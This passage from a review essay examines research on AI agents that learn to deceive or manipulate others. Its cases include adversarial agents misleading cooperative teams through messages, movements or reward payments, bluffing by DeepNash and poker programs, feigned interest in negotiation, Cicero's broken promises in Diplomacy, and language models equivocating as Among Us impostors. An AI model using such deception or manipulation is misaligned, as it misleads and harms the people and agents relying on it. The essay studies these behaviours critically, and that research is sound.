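| Signaller's policy | Influence, fixed target | Target's payoff, fixed | Influence, adapting target | Target's payoff, adapting |
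|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Always defends | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Defends only if weak | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Defends or retreats at random | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

A signaller has the most influence on a fixed target when it chooses its signals at random. The target responds to every retreat but learns nothing about the signaller's type. A signaller that reverses the honest code has as much influence as an honest one, but the target gets every decision wrong. If the target adapts, it learns to ignore random signals and to read the reversed code correctly. Only informative signals then earn any influence, and the target benefits from them.

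The table also shows that universal bluffing earns no influence reward, since a move that never varies can't change anything. The influence reward can therefore make honesty the better choice. When everyone plays honestly, retreats are rare, so a retreat earns ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and a defence only 0.11. A weak signaller gives up 1 by retreating instead of bluffing but gains about 2.2β in influence reward, so it stays honest if β is above about 0.46. A strong signaller would give up 3 by retreating, so it stays honest if β is below about 1.37. Honest play is stable between these values, although it was not stable under the game's own payoffs. With a larger β, some strong signallers retreat just to provoke an attack. Jaques and colleagues similarly caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on how the designer balances the two rewards.

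Three results from the message experiment support Jaques and colleagues' argument. In Cleanup, agents did best when the choice of symbol was trained on influence alone, with α at zero. Influence exceeded its own average in fewer than one time step in ten, as one would expect if listeners responded only when a message was worth acting on. Finally, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, how much messages influenced an agent correlated with how much reward the agent earned, at 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

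Those correlations are consistent with the messages being useful but don't establish that the messages caused the higher reward. Settings that make training go well could produce both attentive listeners and high scores. In Harvest, influence accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward. In the experiment on influence through actions, the best Cleanup setting also rewarded the influenced agents for being influenced. Those agents had a reason to respond whether or not responding earned them apples, so that result can't support the claim that listeners follow only what is useful.

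Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that lies loses its influence over time, and that this may not hold in one-shot encounters. Repeated meetings may not prevent lying either, because a sender can save its lie for the round that matters most, as in the twenty-round game.

Much of the later work on influence rewards avoids the problem by giving all agents the same goal. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) rewards agents for reaching situations in which they can affect one another, such as a robot standing in another's path, but all the agents share one environmental reward. It also describes an earlier method that increases the mutual information associated with good collaboration and reduces that associated with bad collaboration, which implies that influence can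 help or harm. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists methods that use influence to encourage helpful behaviour in others, discourage harmful behaviour or alter others' returns. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a shared team reward with an influence reward, but bases the latter on an agent's effect on the environment rather than on other agents' choices. Success in these settings is weak evidence about agents whose goals conflict. One recent exception is *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded language models for steering votes in hidden-role games, where some of the voters are opponents.

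### One selfish agent in a team that communicates

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when one member of a cooperative team starts maximising only its own reward. The agents moved around grid worlds where they had to cover an area or reach assigned goals. Each agent turned what it saw into a list of numbers and sent this to its neighbours, which combined it with their own information and passed the result on. One agent's message could therefore affect others several links away.

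Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to act and communicate in ways that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. They then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained it to maximise its own reward, keeping the other agents' policies frozen. The selfish agent received no bonus for misleading anyone or for lowering the team's score.

The selfish agent learned manipulative messages and did significantly better than the cooperative agents. Blumenkamp and Prorok had predicted this when agents draw their rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources, because an agent that misreports what it has seen can keep more for itself. To examine the messages, they trained a separate network to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had seen from its messages. Such a network can show what the selfish agent's messages would lead teammates to infer.

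Jaques and colleagues relied on listeners learning to ignore unhelpful messages, but the listeners in this experiment were no longer learning. They had been trained to trust messages from teammates that shared their goal, and they could not adjust when one sender became selfish. If they had resumed training alongside the selfish agent, they could have learned to discount its messages, although they might then have lost some of the benefit of communicating with each other.

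The setup also gave the selfish agent an unusual advantage. During training, the learning signal passed through its teammates' networks, so its updates accounted for how its messages changed the probabilities of their actions. An agent learning by ordinary trial and error would have to discover those effects from its own rewards. The experiment shows that selfishness and trusting teammates are enough to make misleading messages worth learning, but it may overstate how easily agents would learn to send them.

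### Influence as a method of attack

Agents without a message channel can also mislead a team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent to make a cooperative team fail through its physical behaviour alone. The attacker could not read the other agents' policies or alter their observations. During training, it saw the full state of the game and learned to predict the others' actions by watching them. In deployment, it had only its own observations.

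Their method starts from the mutual information that Jaques and colleagues used, but splits it into two parts:

*I* = *H*(victim's action) − *H*(victim's action | attacker's action)

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and both terms take the state and the victims' current actions as given. The attacker can increase *I* by making the victim's behaviour more varied, which raises the first term. It can also lower the second term by choosing actions that match what the victim was going to do anyway. The victim then looks heavily influenced even though its behaviour has not changed.

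Li, Guo and colleagues therefore kept only the first term. A victim that behaves more erratically doesn't necessarily make the team fail, so they changed the term to give the attacker extra reward for pushing each victim towards particular actions. A second learning agent picks the actions that would harm the team most.

They tested the attack on twelve simulated tasks, six in StarCraft II and six in which several agents control the joints of one body. It beat the rival attacks in ten of the twelve. In one StarCraft battle, the attacker's movements split its allies into two groups, so that some met the enemy while others were still on their way. The allies also spread their fire over many enemies when they should have concentrated it.

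They then ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The attacker aimed to increase the distances between robots. Over ten trials per method, their attack scored 5.43 more on average than the best rival attack. Under the other attacks, the attacker drove away and the remaining robots gathered as usual. Under this one, a robot left the group to join the attacker. That robot acted on the false premise that the attacker was a teammate trying to gather, so the attack meets the broad definition of deception.

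The split between the two terms also matters for the influence reward in cooperative settings. When Li, Guo and colleagues put the second term back, the attack became weaker, and in one task it did worse than a simple attack with no influence reward. An agent that scores high on mutual information may therefore have learned mainly to fit in with the others. Jaques and colleagues' runs with informative movements show that agents can learn more than this, but high measured influence alone doesn't prove that an agent has changed anyone's behaviour.

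Two parts of the original argument fail here. The victims had fixed policies, so they could not learn to ignore the attacker however often it fooled them. They also had no separate communication channel to ignore. A robot that has to gather with others must respond to their positions, and an attacker can exploit that response without sending a message. Unlike Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent, this attacker was rewarded for the team's failure, so the experiment shows how much damage influence can do, but not that agents would cause such damage for their own benefit.

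### Paying other agents

Jaques and colleagues' argument also assumes that listeners learn only from the environment's reward. Some methods instead let agents reward one another directly, so that each can encourage the behaviour it wants. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review with no new experiments, Chelărescu (2021) warns that this gives agents unprecedented access to one another's learning.

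His main example is set in Harvest. An agent with an unlimited budget for gifts could reward the others for staying where they are. They would explore less and leave most of the apples to the giver, which could even use up the supply. The methods he reviews would not prevent this, because they assume that all agents have similar policies and similar ideas of what is desirable. He notes that in one study, gifts worked best when they were deducted from the giver's own reward. That would also reduce what the giver gains from this kind of manipulation. He suggests research on letting agents reject gifts based on the giver's reputation.

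This example is better described as manipulation than deception, since the giver has changed what the receiver is trying to get rather than what it believes. Chelărescu calls it deception because the receivers adopt a policy that is not in their own interest. But an agent that stays put because it is rewarded for doing so is not mistaken about its reward, and its choice is wrong only by the environment's original reward.

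*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested manipulation of this kind on simulated robots. The robots used an existing method in which each agent learns how much reward to give the others, and each receiver adds this to the reward it gets from the environment. The receivers had no way to check whether the reward another agent gave them was reasonable.

The main test was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only while a set number of other agents pull a lever. Moving costs 1, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did the pulling. Nikkhoo and colleagues tried two agents with one needed at the lever, four agents with two needed, and four with three needed. They also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One agent then manipulated the others in one of four ways:

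- It ignored the payments it received but went on paying others to influence them.
- It sent every other agent a constant payment of 50, far more than any reward in the game.
- It did nothing at all.
- It tried to minimise its own reward, which also discouraged others from paying it.

With the constant payment, cooperation collapsed. The agents escaped in some of the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but almost never after that. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the payment is so much larger than every other reward that the receivers stop changing their policies. This explanation is incomplete, because adding 50 to the reward for every action doesn't change the differences between actions, so in principle the receivers should still learn to open the door. Two other effects could explain the failure. Very large rewards make the learning signal noisier. Also, if payments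 continue only while an episode lasts, an agent that leaves to collect 10 gives up 50 for every further step it could have stayed. In that case, the receivers have correctly learned to stay, because the manipulator controls the reward and has made staying worth more than leaving.

When the manipulator ignored incoming payments, it earned more than its teammates, but the team also learned the task faster. The time to reach the best total fell from 20,000 to 12,500 episodes with two agents, and from 14,000 to 10,500 with four agents when two were needed at the lever. Self-interested influence can therefore help a group even as the influencer takes a larger share of the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the manipulator again earned the highest reward, but the pair could not reach the best joint outcome.

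When the task needed every agent, one agent doing nothing reduced the success rate to zero. With four agents and only two needed at the lever, the others completed the task without the idle one. Idling is more a failure to cooperate than a manipulation, which matters when interpreting the follow-up study.

The extended version of *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker that adjusts its mix of payments and actions as it learns. It also tested a newer training method, published in 2024, that encourages agents to return favours. Without an attacker, teams trained this way succeeded 80–90% of the time. With one, success fell below 10% in the prisoner's dilemma. It fell close to zero in the Escape Room with three of four agents needed at the lever, and in Stag Hunt, where each agent can take a safe payoff of 1 or try for a payoff of 5 that requires everyone's participation.

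The large effect in Stag Hunt shows little about influence, because a single agent can make the hunt fail by staying away. The Escape Room game that needs two of four agents is more informative, because the other three could finish without the attacker. They did so in the 2023 experiments when the attacker was merely idle, but success stayed below 30% under the new attack. The attacker therefore seems to have changed its teammates' behavior as well as withholding its own help, although the two experiments used different training methods. The attack made hardly any difference against the older payment method in the prisoner's dilemma.

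The receivers in these experiments kept learning throughout and met the manipulator over thousands of episodes. Neither protected them, because the manipulator partly controlled what they learned from.

### When influence helps the agents it affects

Agents that gain from influence seem to become useful or manipulative depending on whether they meet repeatedly, whether the influenced agents keep learning, and whether the agents share enough interests for useful signals to be worth sending.

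Repeated interaction protects listeners only by giving them a chance to respond to past lies. A robot with a fixed policy can follow the same attacker's misleading signals every time they meet. Even a listener that adapts gets little protection from repetition if one decision matters much more than the rest or if the speaker can move on to a new listener. Jaques and colleagues' games had many steps of roughly similar importance, which made a reputation for useful signals worth keeping.

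Continued learning offers better protection, but the listener has to learn from a reward that the influencer cannot alter, and adapt at least as fast as the influencer changes its signals. An agent in Cleanup that follows a false signal finds no apple, which gives it some reason not to follow the next one, unless it also receives a reward of 50 for following the signal.

Shared interests reduce the need for either protection, because the speaker then has little reason to mislead. But an influence reward weakens this condition by giving every agent a private gain from changing what the others do. In the war game, with β at 2, strong signallers would sometimes retreat just to make the target attack, leaving both worse off. A team with a common goal could have the same problem if its designer set the influence reward too high.

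The experiments don't show how much each condition contributes, because they differ in several ways at once. Jaques and colleagues studied learning agents with partly shared interests, while the two studies with frozen teams also introduced an agent with different goals. A cleaner test would freeze the listeners from the message experiment and continue training the speakers on influence alone. If messages stay useful because listeners can stop responding, the messages should become less informative while the speakers' influence stays the same or grows.

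## Does deception arise from the task reward alone?

Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent learned to mislead its team using only its own reward, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Most agents have to discover a deception by trying actions and seeing what reward they get. This is easy in the war game, but it may not be in games where a deception takes many steps.

### How a bluff spreads in the war game

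Suppose a signaller starts out honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak. For each type, strong or weak, it stores an estimate of each move's payoff. After each game, it shifts the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate but tries the other 5% of the time. The target also learns, always making the move that has given it the best payoffs so far.

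1. The target learns to trust a defence. Even with the signaller's random moves, strong signallers make 99% of the defences and weak ones make 68% of the retreats. The target therefore earns most by holding back after a defence and attacking after a retreat.
2. A weak signaller that retreats gets 1. One time in twenty it defends at random, and gets 2.
3. If its estimate for defending when weak started at 0, seven of these accidents raise it to 1.04, just above the 1 that it expects from retreating. The signaller is weak in one game in ten, so this takes about 1,400 games.
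4. The weak signaller now defends by habit. Strong signallers still make 90% of all defences, so the target still does best to hold back.

The signaller stores four numbers, none of which describes the target or its beliefs. Ward and colleagues reach the equilibrium of the Shutdown Game by a similar sequence, using best responses instead of learning.

The bluff may not last if the target keeps learning. Once every signaller defends by habit, the only retreats are random ones, and 90% of those come from strong signallers, so the target learns to hold back after a retreat as well. Weak signallers then go back to retreating, and the two sides start to cycle between honesty and bluffing. The cycle could stop if weak signallers bluffed 55% of the time and the target attacked after half of all retreats, but learners that always switch to whatever looks best will overshoot this mixture.

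### Why learning may miss a deception

This bluff takes one move, is rewarded immediately, and is possible in one game in ten. If only one signaller in a thousand were weak, the seven accidents would take about 140,000 games to occur, even against a target that always attacked after a retreat.

Longer deceptions are much harder to find by accident. Suppose a weak signaller has to defend three times in a row before the target holds back. Each defence loses it 1 point, and escaping the attack earns it 4. The full bluff therefore gains 1 point, but one or two defences lose points. A signaller that defends at random 5% of the time completes the bluff in one weak game in 8,000 and defends only once or twice in 14% of them. It therefore fails more than 1,100 times for each success, and will probably learn to avoid defending before it discovers that three defences gain a point.

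An adapting target makes this worse, because a bluff that works early in training may stop working before the signaller learns to rely on it.

### Robots that competed for food

Some of the best measurements of deception come from robots whose behaviour evolved. Unlike in reinforcement learning, each robot keeps the same controller for life, and its score determines whether the next generation inherits that controller. But as in reinforcement learning, the score can leave out any reward for misleading others.

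Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close up. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food or lost one if it was at the poison. It could also, without losing points, switch on a blue light that the other robots could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

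Each controller had ten inputs wired directly to three outputs, with 30 connection strengths that evolution could adjust. It had nothing like a model of what another robot believed.

Floreano and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, 20 times each, for 500 generations. The robots in a group were either clones or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individuals or the best groups. In three of the four versions, the lights helped robots find food. When selection favoured the best groups of clones, for example, robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other 8. Their companions approached the light in all 12 food runs and avoided it in 7 of the 8 poison runs.

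The exception was the version with unrelated robots and individual selection, where each robot competed with the others in its group. In all 20 runs, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of them, robots still tended to approach blue light. These groups also scored lower than similar groups whose lights Floreano and colleagues had disabled, so being able to signal made the robots worse off on average.

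Robots probably became attracted to blue light before any of them exploited that attraction. In early generations they flashed at random, and since they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there. Approaching the light therefore helped robots find food, and flashing elsewhere could then draw competitors away. The war game follows the same order, since the target must first learn to trust a defence. The robots' attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations.

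A follow-up suggests that the robots were mainly concealing the food. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first ran an experiment in which robots were forced to flash at random throughout, and confirmed that the light became a useful guide to the food. When flashing was allowed to evolve, the information the light gave about the food peaked at generation 16 and had fallen sharply by generation 46. Robots flashed less everywhere, but cut back most near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up for more than half the time they were there.

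The light still carried a little information, because many robots were at the food even though few of them flashed. Approaching the light was therefore probably not a mistake on average. This fits concealment better than false signalling, although the lower scores in 2007 show that the lights could also do harm.

Mitri and colleagues also explain why the concealment was incomplete. As robots responded less to blue light, flashing near the food harmed a robot less, so selection against it weakened. To see how much of the remaining flashing came from random mutation, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then flashed near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light remained just as informative because more robots had found the food. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could face a similar limit, since the reward for misleading a target shrinks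 as the target learns to ignore the signal.

### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to negotiate in English over how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each side, but they value the items differently and cannot see each other's values. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

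The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One copy then practised against another and was rewarded for the points it scored. Lewis and colleagues kept the second copy fixed, because training both copies made the messages drift from human language. They also tried a planning method in which the agent generated ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

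The table gives the agent's average score followed by its partner's, counting a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

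Training against a fixed partner taught the agents to bargain harder than people would tolerate. The agents often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitation agent, but people tended to walk away.

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in something worthless to it and later gave it up as a concession. In their example, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at 0. It offered a person the ball in return for all the rest, including four worthless books. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and got its maximum of 10 points.

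Lewis and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and the transcript has a simpler explanation. An agent that always starts by asking for nearly everything and then backs down would produce the same conversation, whatever the books were worth to it. Counting how often the agents made and dropped such demands before and after reinforcement learning would show whether they learned the tactic from the reward. The agents might also have picked it up from the human negotiations, although Lewis and colleagues say the people in those were generally honest.

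The planning agent's simulations let it predict replies, which could help it find a useful misleading message that imitation would be unlikely to produce. It can predict what a partner will say without explicitly estimating what the partner believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the game as one of four settings for studying deception by language models.

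### Bluffing in poker and Stratego

A good poker player has to bluff. Suppose the pot holds 100 and a player bets another 100. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player never bluffs, opponents can safely fold every time it bets, and it wins less with its strong hands. The reward for winning chips is therefore enough to make bluffing worthwhile.

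Many poker programs learn by regret minimisation, which gradually favours the actions that would have done better in hindsight. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Theory therefore predicts that these poker programs will learn to bluff, and roughly how often.

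The example usually cited is much less informative than this. Park and colleagues (2023), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, point to a video of Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, playing five professionals. Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards, and the others folded. One hand shows that Pluribus could bluff, but not how often it did. Poker programs that search ahead also estimate which cards their opponents might hold, so they are a poor test of whether an agent can learn to bluff without modelling its opponents.

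DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built, is a better test. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are, but learn a piece's rank only when it fights, and games often last hundreds of moves. DeepNash trains only by playing itself, without searching ahead or explicitly modeling its opponent's hidden pieces.

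Its training method deals with the kind of cycling that undid the bluff in the war game. It adds two terms to each player's reward:

adjusted reward = game reward − η log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) + η log(π′(*a*′)/π′_ref(*a*′))

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the player's policy gives the player's action, π_ref(*a*) is the probability under a reference policy, and the primed symbols are the same quantities for the opponent. The constant η sets the strength of the effect. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does, which discourages large changes in policy. Once the policies stop changing, they become the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple two-player zero-sum games, this sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium.

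DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. Perolat and colleagues illustrate its bluffing with three positions from these matches:

- DeepNash chased a piece of rank 8 with a hidden piece of rank 2, as if it were the top-ranked 10. The opponent attacked the piece with its Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy.
- DeepNash moved its hidden 10 in a way that looked like a weaker piece bluffing. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it.
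- DeepNash brought a hidden 2 close to the opponent's 10, where it could pass for a Spy. This helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

These are selected examples, and Perolat and colleagues infer what the opponents were thinking from their moves. They acknowledge that they are describing the play as a human observer might.

DeepNash's own calculations are firmer evidence that it gives weight to keeping its pieces hidden, because this evidence doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent believed. In one position, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while the opponent had revealed most of its strongest ones. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. In another, it could have captured a 6 with a hidden 9, but the capture was not among the three moves it considered.

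DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Ataraxos uses a network to estimate its opponent's hidden pieces while it searches for a move. But that network trains on games played by the finished self-play policy, so the policy learned to play without it. The network also predicts only what the opponent's pieces are, whereas Bayesian belief manipulation requires predicting what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces.

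The same method won all four 50-game series against three leading players of Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues say that playing well requires more bluffing in Barrage than in the full game. These wins are therefore indirect evidence that the program bluffs well, though they don't show how often it bluffs.

AlphaStar's feints in StarCraft II are weaker evidence about the task reward, because its training also drew on games by human experts.

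### Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game much closer to Rescue the General. Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one Impostor, whose role they do not know, tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. If an active Crewmate outside the beam's range sees a freezing, or 200 steps have passed since the last vote, the players move to a room where they can vote to jail someone. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate is still active.

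An agent gets a reward of 4 for winning and −4 for losing. A Crewmate also gets 0.25 for collecting or delivering fuel and loses 1 if the Impostor freezes it. The Impostor gets 1 for each Crewmate it freezes, but nothing extra for looking innocent.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, each in ten runs of a billion steps. All ten runs with the standard agent ended with the Impostor winning mainly by freezing the Crewmates. The other kind received extra training in working out the players' roles. Five of its runs ended the same way, but in three the Crewmates won mainly by voting, and in two they won mainly by delivering fuel.

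In some runs, the Impostor learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates, which keeps the attack hidden. The closest example of framing an innocent player comes from a single episode, in which the Impostor stayed near a pink Crewmate, tried to freeze it and missed. In the vote that followed, the other players split their suspicion between the two and finally jailed the pink Crewmate. Kopparapu and colleagues present the framing as an after-the-fact interpretation. The Crewmates may simply have confused two players standing close together.

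Kopparapu and colleagues measured how well the Crewmates' networks predicted roles. The error fell early in the runs that the Crewmates later dominated, but by the end it was similar in all three groups of runs. They suggest that the Impostors had improved. If so, this error could measure concealment, though it would need to be compared with the error of Crewmates facing an Impostor that had stopped learning.

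### Why the red players in Rescue the General may have differed

When Aitchison and colleagues trained red players on the game's own rewards, the players did not learn to deceive. The table compares their situation with the others.

| Setting | What deception takes | When reward arrives | Opponents in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War game | One move | At once | Fixed | Bluffing |
| Foraging robots | Controlling a light | Every 50 milliseconds | Other evolving robots | Measured concealment, some false signals |
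| Deal or No Deal | A demand and a concession | End of the negotiation | Fixed | Feigned interest, rate unknown |
| DeepNash | Often several moves | End of the game | Itself | Bluffs in selected positions |
| Hidden Agenda | Many steps | After each freezing and at the end | Four learning Crewmates | Hidden attacks, one disputed case of framing |
| Rescue the General | Many steps | End of the game | Mainly four learning blue soldiers | No deception by red |

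The length of the deception probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepNash learned bluffs that pay off several moves later in games that last hundreds of moves.

Infrequent reward alone does not explain the result either. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This shows that an agent can learn long-term strategy from a single reward at the end of a game, although these scores do not measure deception.

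Such agents need a great deal of practice, and the red players in Rescue the General may have had too little. The simulator that Straka and colleagues released can run more than 40 million frames a second, so in principle it could produce as many frames in eight seconds as there were interactions in a whole run of Rescue the General, though learning from those frames would take much longer.

Rewards were also uneven in Rescue the General, where blue received part of its reward early but red had to wait until the end of the game. The Bayesian belief manipulation bonus rewarded red for its individual actions, so it may have helped partly by giving red more frequent feedback.

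The balance between the two sides looks to me like the most neglected difference, and it would be easy to vary.

In self-play, an agent plays an opponent of its own strength and wins about half its games, so a slightly better bluff slightly raises its win rate. Ordinary red players in Rescue the General lost almost every game, so they had few successes to learn from. Kopparapu and colleagues describe the same problem in Hidden Agenda, where the winning side became so efficient that the losing side received too little feedback to find a counter-strategy.

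Aitchison and colleagues' software includes a scenario, Wolf, that would help to test this. It has no blue soldiers, and one red player has to kill three green players before they discover it. Kopparapu and colleagues varied the balance and intermediate rewards of their game, but they ran each setting only once and were looking for a variety of strategies, not deception.

An opponent can also be too weak for deception to be worth learning. The standard Impostor in Hidden Agenda could win by freezing Crewmates who rarely voted it out, so it had little to gain from more elaborate deception.

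## Deception by language-model agents in games

The Impostors in Hidden Agenda had to learn to hide by trial and error, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing full of people denying, deflecting and accusing. This makes deception easy to elicit from a language model, but its cause is hard to identify. The sources of deceptive behaviour listed in *AI Deception* include imitation of training data and rewards that fail to capture what the designer wanted.

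Something also has to lead the model to mislead the other players in a particular game. Its instructions may give it a role it must conceal, such as a secret killer. The rules may reward misleading others more than being honest, without assigning such a role. Or developers may have trained the model on that reward, so that messages that earned more of it became more frequent. A model that only reads about a role or reward in its prompt isn't learning from reward, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would produce.

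### Cicero's honesty in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players play as European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the game and negotiates in ordinary English. One part of Cicero plans moves, and a language model writes messages to fit the plan.

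Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. They meant each message to match what Cicero planned to do at the time, but the plan could change before the moves were due.

Park and colleagues disputed this in their 2023 survey, using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. A change of plan doesn't easily explain this promise, because Cicero had already discussed the attack. In another game, Cicero explained an absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This served no plan of attack and looks more like imitation of a human player.

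These transcripts show that Cicero could mislead, but not how often it did so. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Players marked the messages that they considered lies, and a program extracted promised moves from the conversations and compared them with the moves that players actually made. A promise counted as broken if the promised move was missing from the final orders. (Kramár and colleagues, whose 2022 work supplied the idea of a broken commitment, also studied penalties for breaking agreements.)

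Cicero won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. This result is compatible with Park and colleagues' examples of Cicero lying, since it doesn't show that Cicero never lied. Measuring deception by broken promises is also imperfect, because it counts honest changes of plan as deception and misses players who mislead without promising a specific move.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needed to communicate to win. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. The best form of communication gained a player 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Misleading messages can't have contributed much to winning these games, although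 they might matter more against people.

Cicero is weak evidence about learning to deceive for another reason. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the developers used reinforcement learning to choose Cicero's moves, but it did not directly control the messages. Reward may therefore have taught Cicero when to attack an ally, but its messages to the ally came from a model of human conversation.

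### Models told that they are impostors

In Among Us, crewmates complete tasks around a map while one or more impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Chi and colleagues built a text version, AmongAgents, in 2024, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used it in 2025 to study deception by language models. They gave each model a "deception Elo", a rating modelled on chess ratings. Milkowski and Weninger report in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that reasoning models often deceived well but lagged at detecting deception.

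A rating based on results doesn't show how an impostor won, whether by lying well or by killing only when nobody was nearby. As some evidence that talk matters, *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites O'Gara's 2023 finding that in a similar game, Hoodwinked, stronger models deceived better mainly through more persuasive discussion, not different actions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also used simple classifiers to detect deception from the models' internal activity. *Lies We Can See* moves the game into a three-dimensional world, where agents can also mislead by what they do in view of others.

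Milkowski and Weninger analysed the language. They ran 1,100 games of four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Another language model, Gemini, then sorted the deceptive statements into types:

| Type | Example | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | An impostor that killed someone in Electrical claims to have been in Medbay throughout | 2.2% |
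| Concealment | It says it finished its tasks but leaves out the killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Equivocation | It says it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened | 91.2% |
| Missing or uninterpretable | The statement breaks off or makes no sense | 6.0% |

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but does not penalize vagueness. This is plausible, but they tested no model without such training. They also found that equivocation was the most common type of deception among crewmates, who have no kills to hide, so some of it may come from the model losing track of the game. They report the share of each type but not the proportion of all statements that were deceptive, so the result does not show how often Llama 3.2 deceived.

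None of the types reliably predicted who won. Impostors won most games, and their advantage grew when there were more of them. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections (correlation 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections usually have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. Comparing the rate of equivocation per statement would show whether impostors became vaguer under pressure or just talked more.

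The study also used Gemini to classify what each statement was meant to do. Gemini labelled 98% of statements as directives, which try to get others to do something. It labelled 1.7% of impostors' statements as factual assertions, compared with 0.5% of crewmates'. These labels look unreliable, because in three repeat runs Gemini gave only 40.9% of statements the same label every time. If each run had labelled 98% of statements as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%.

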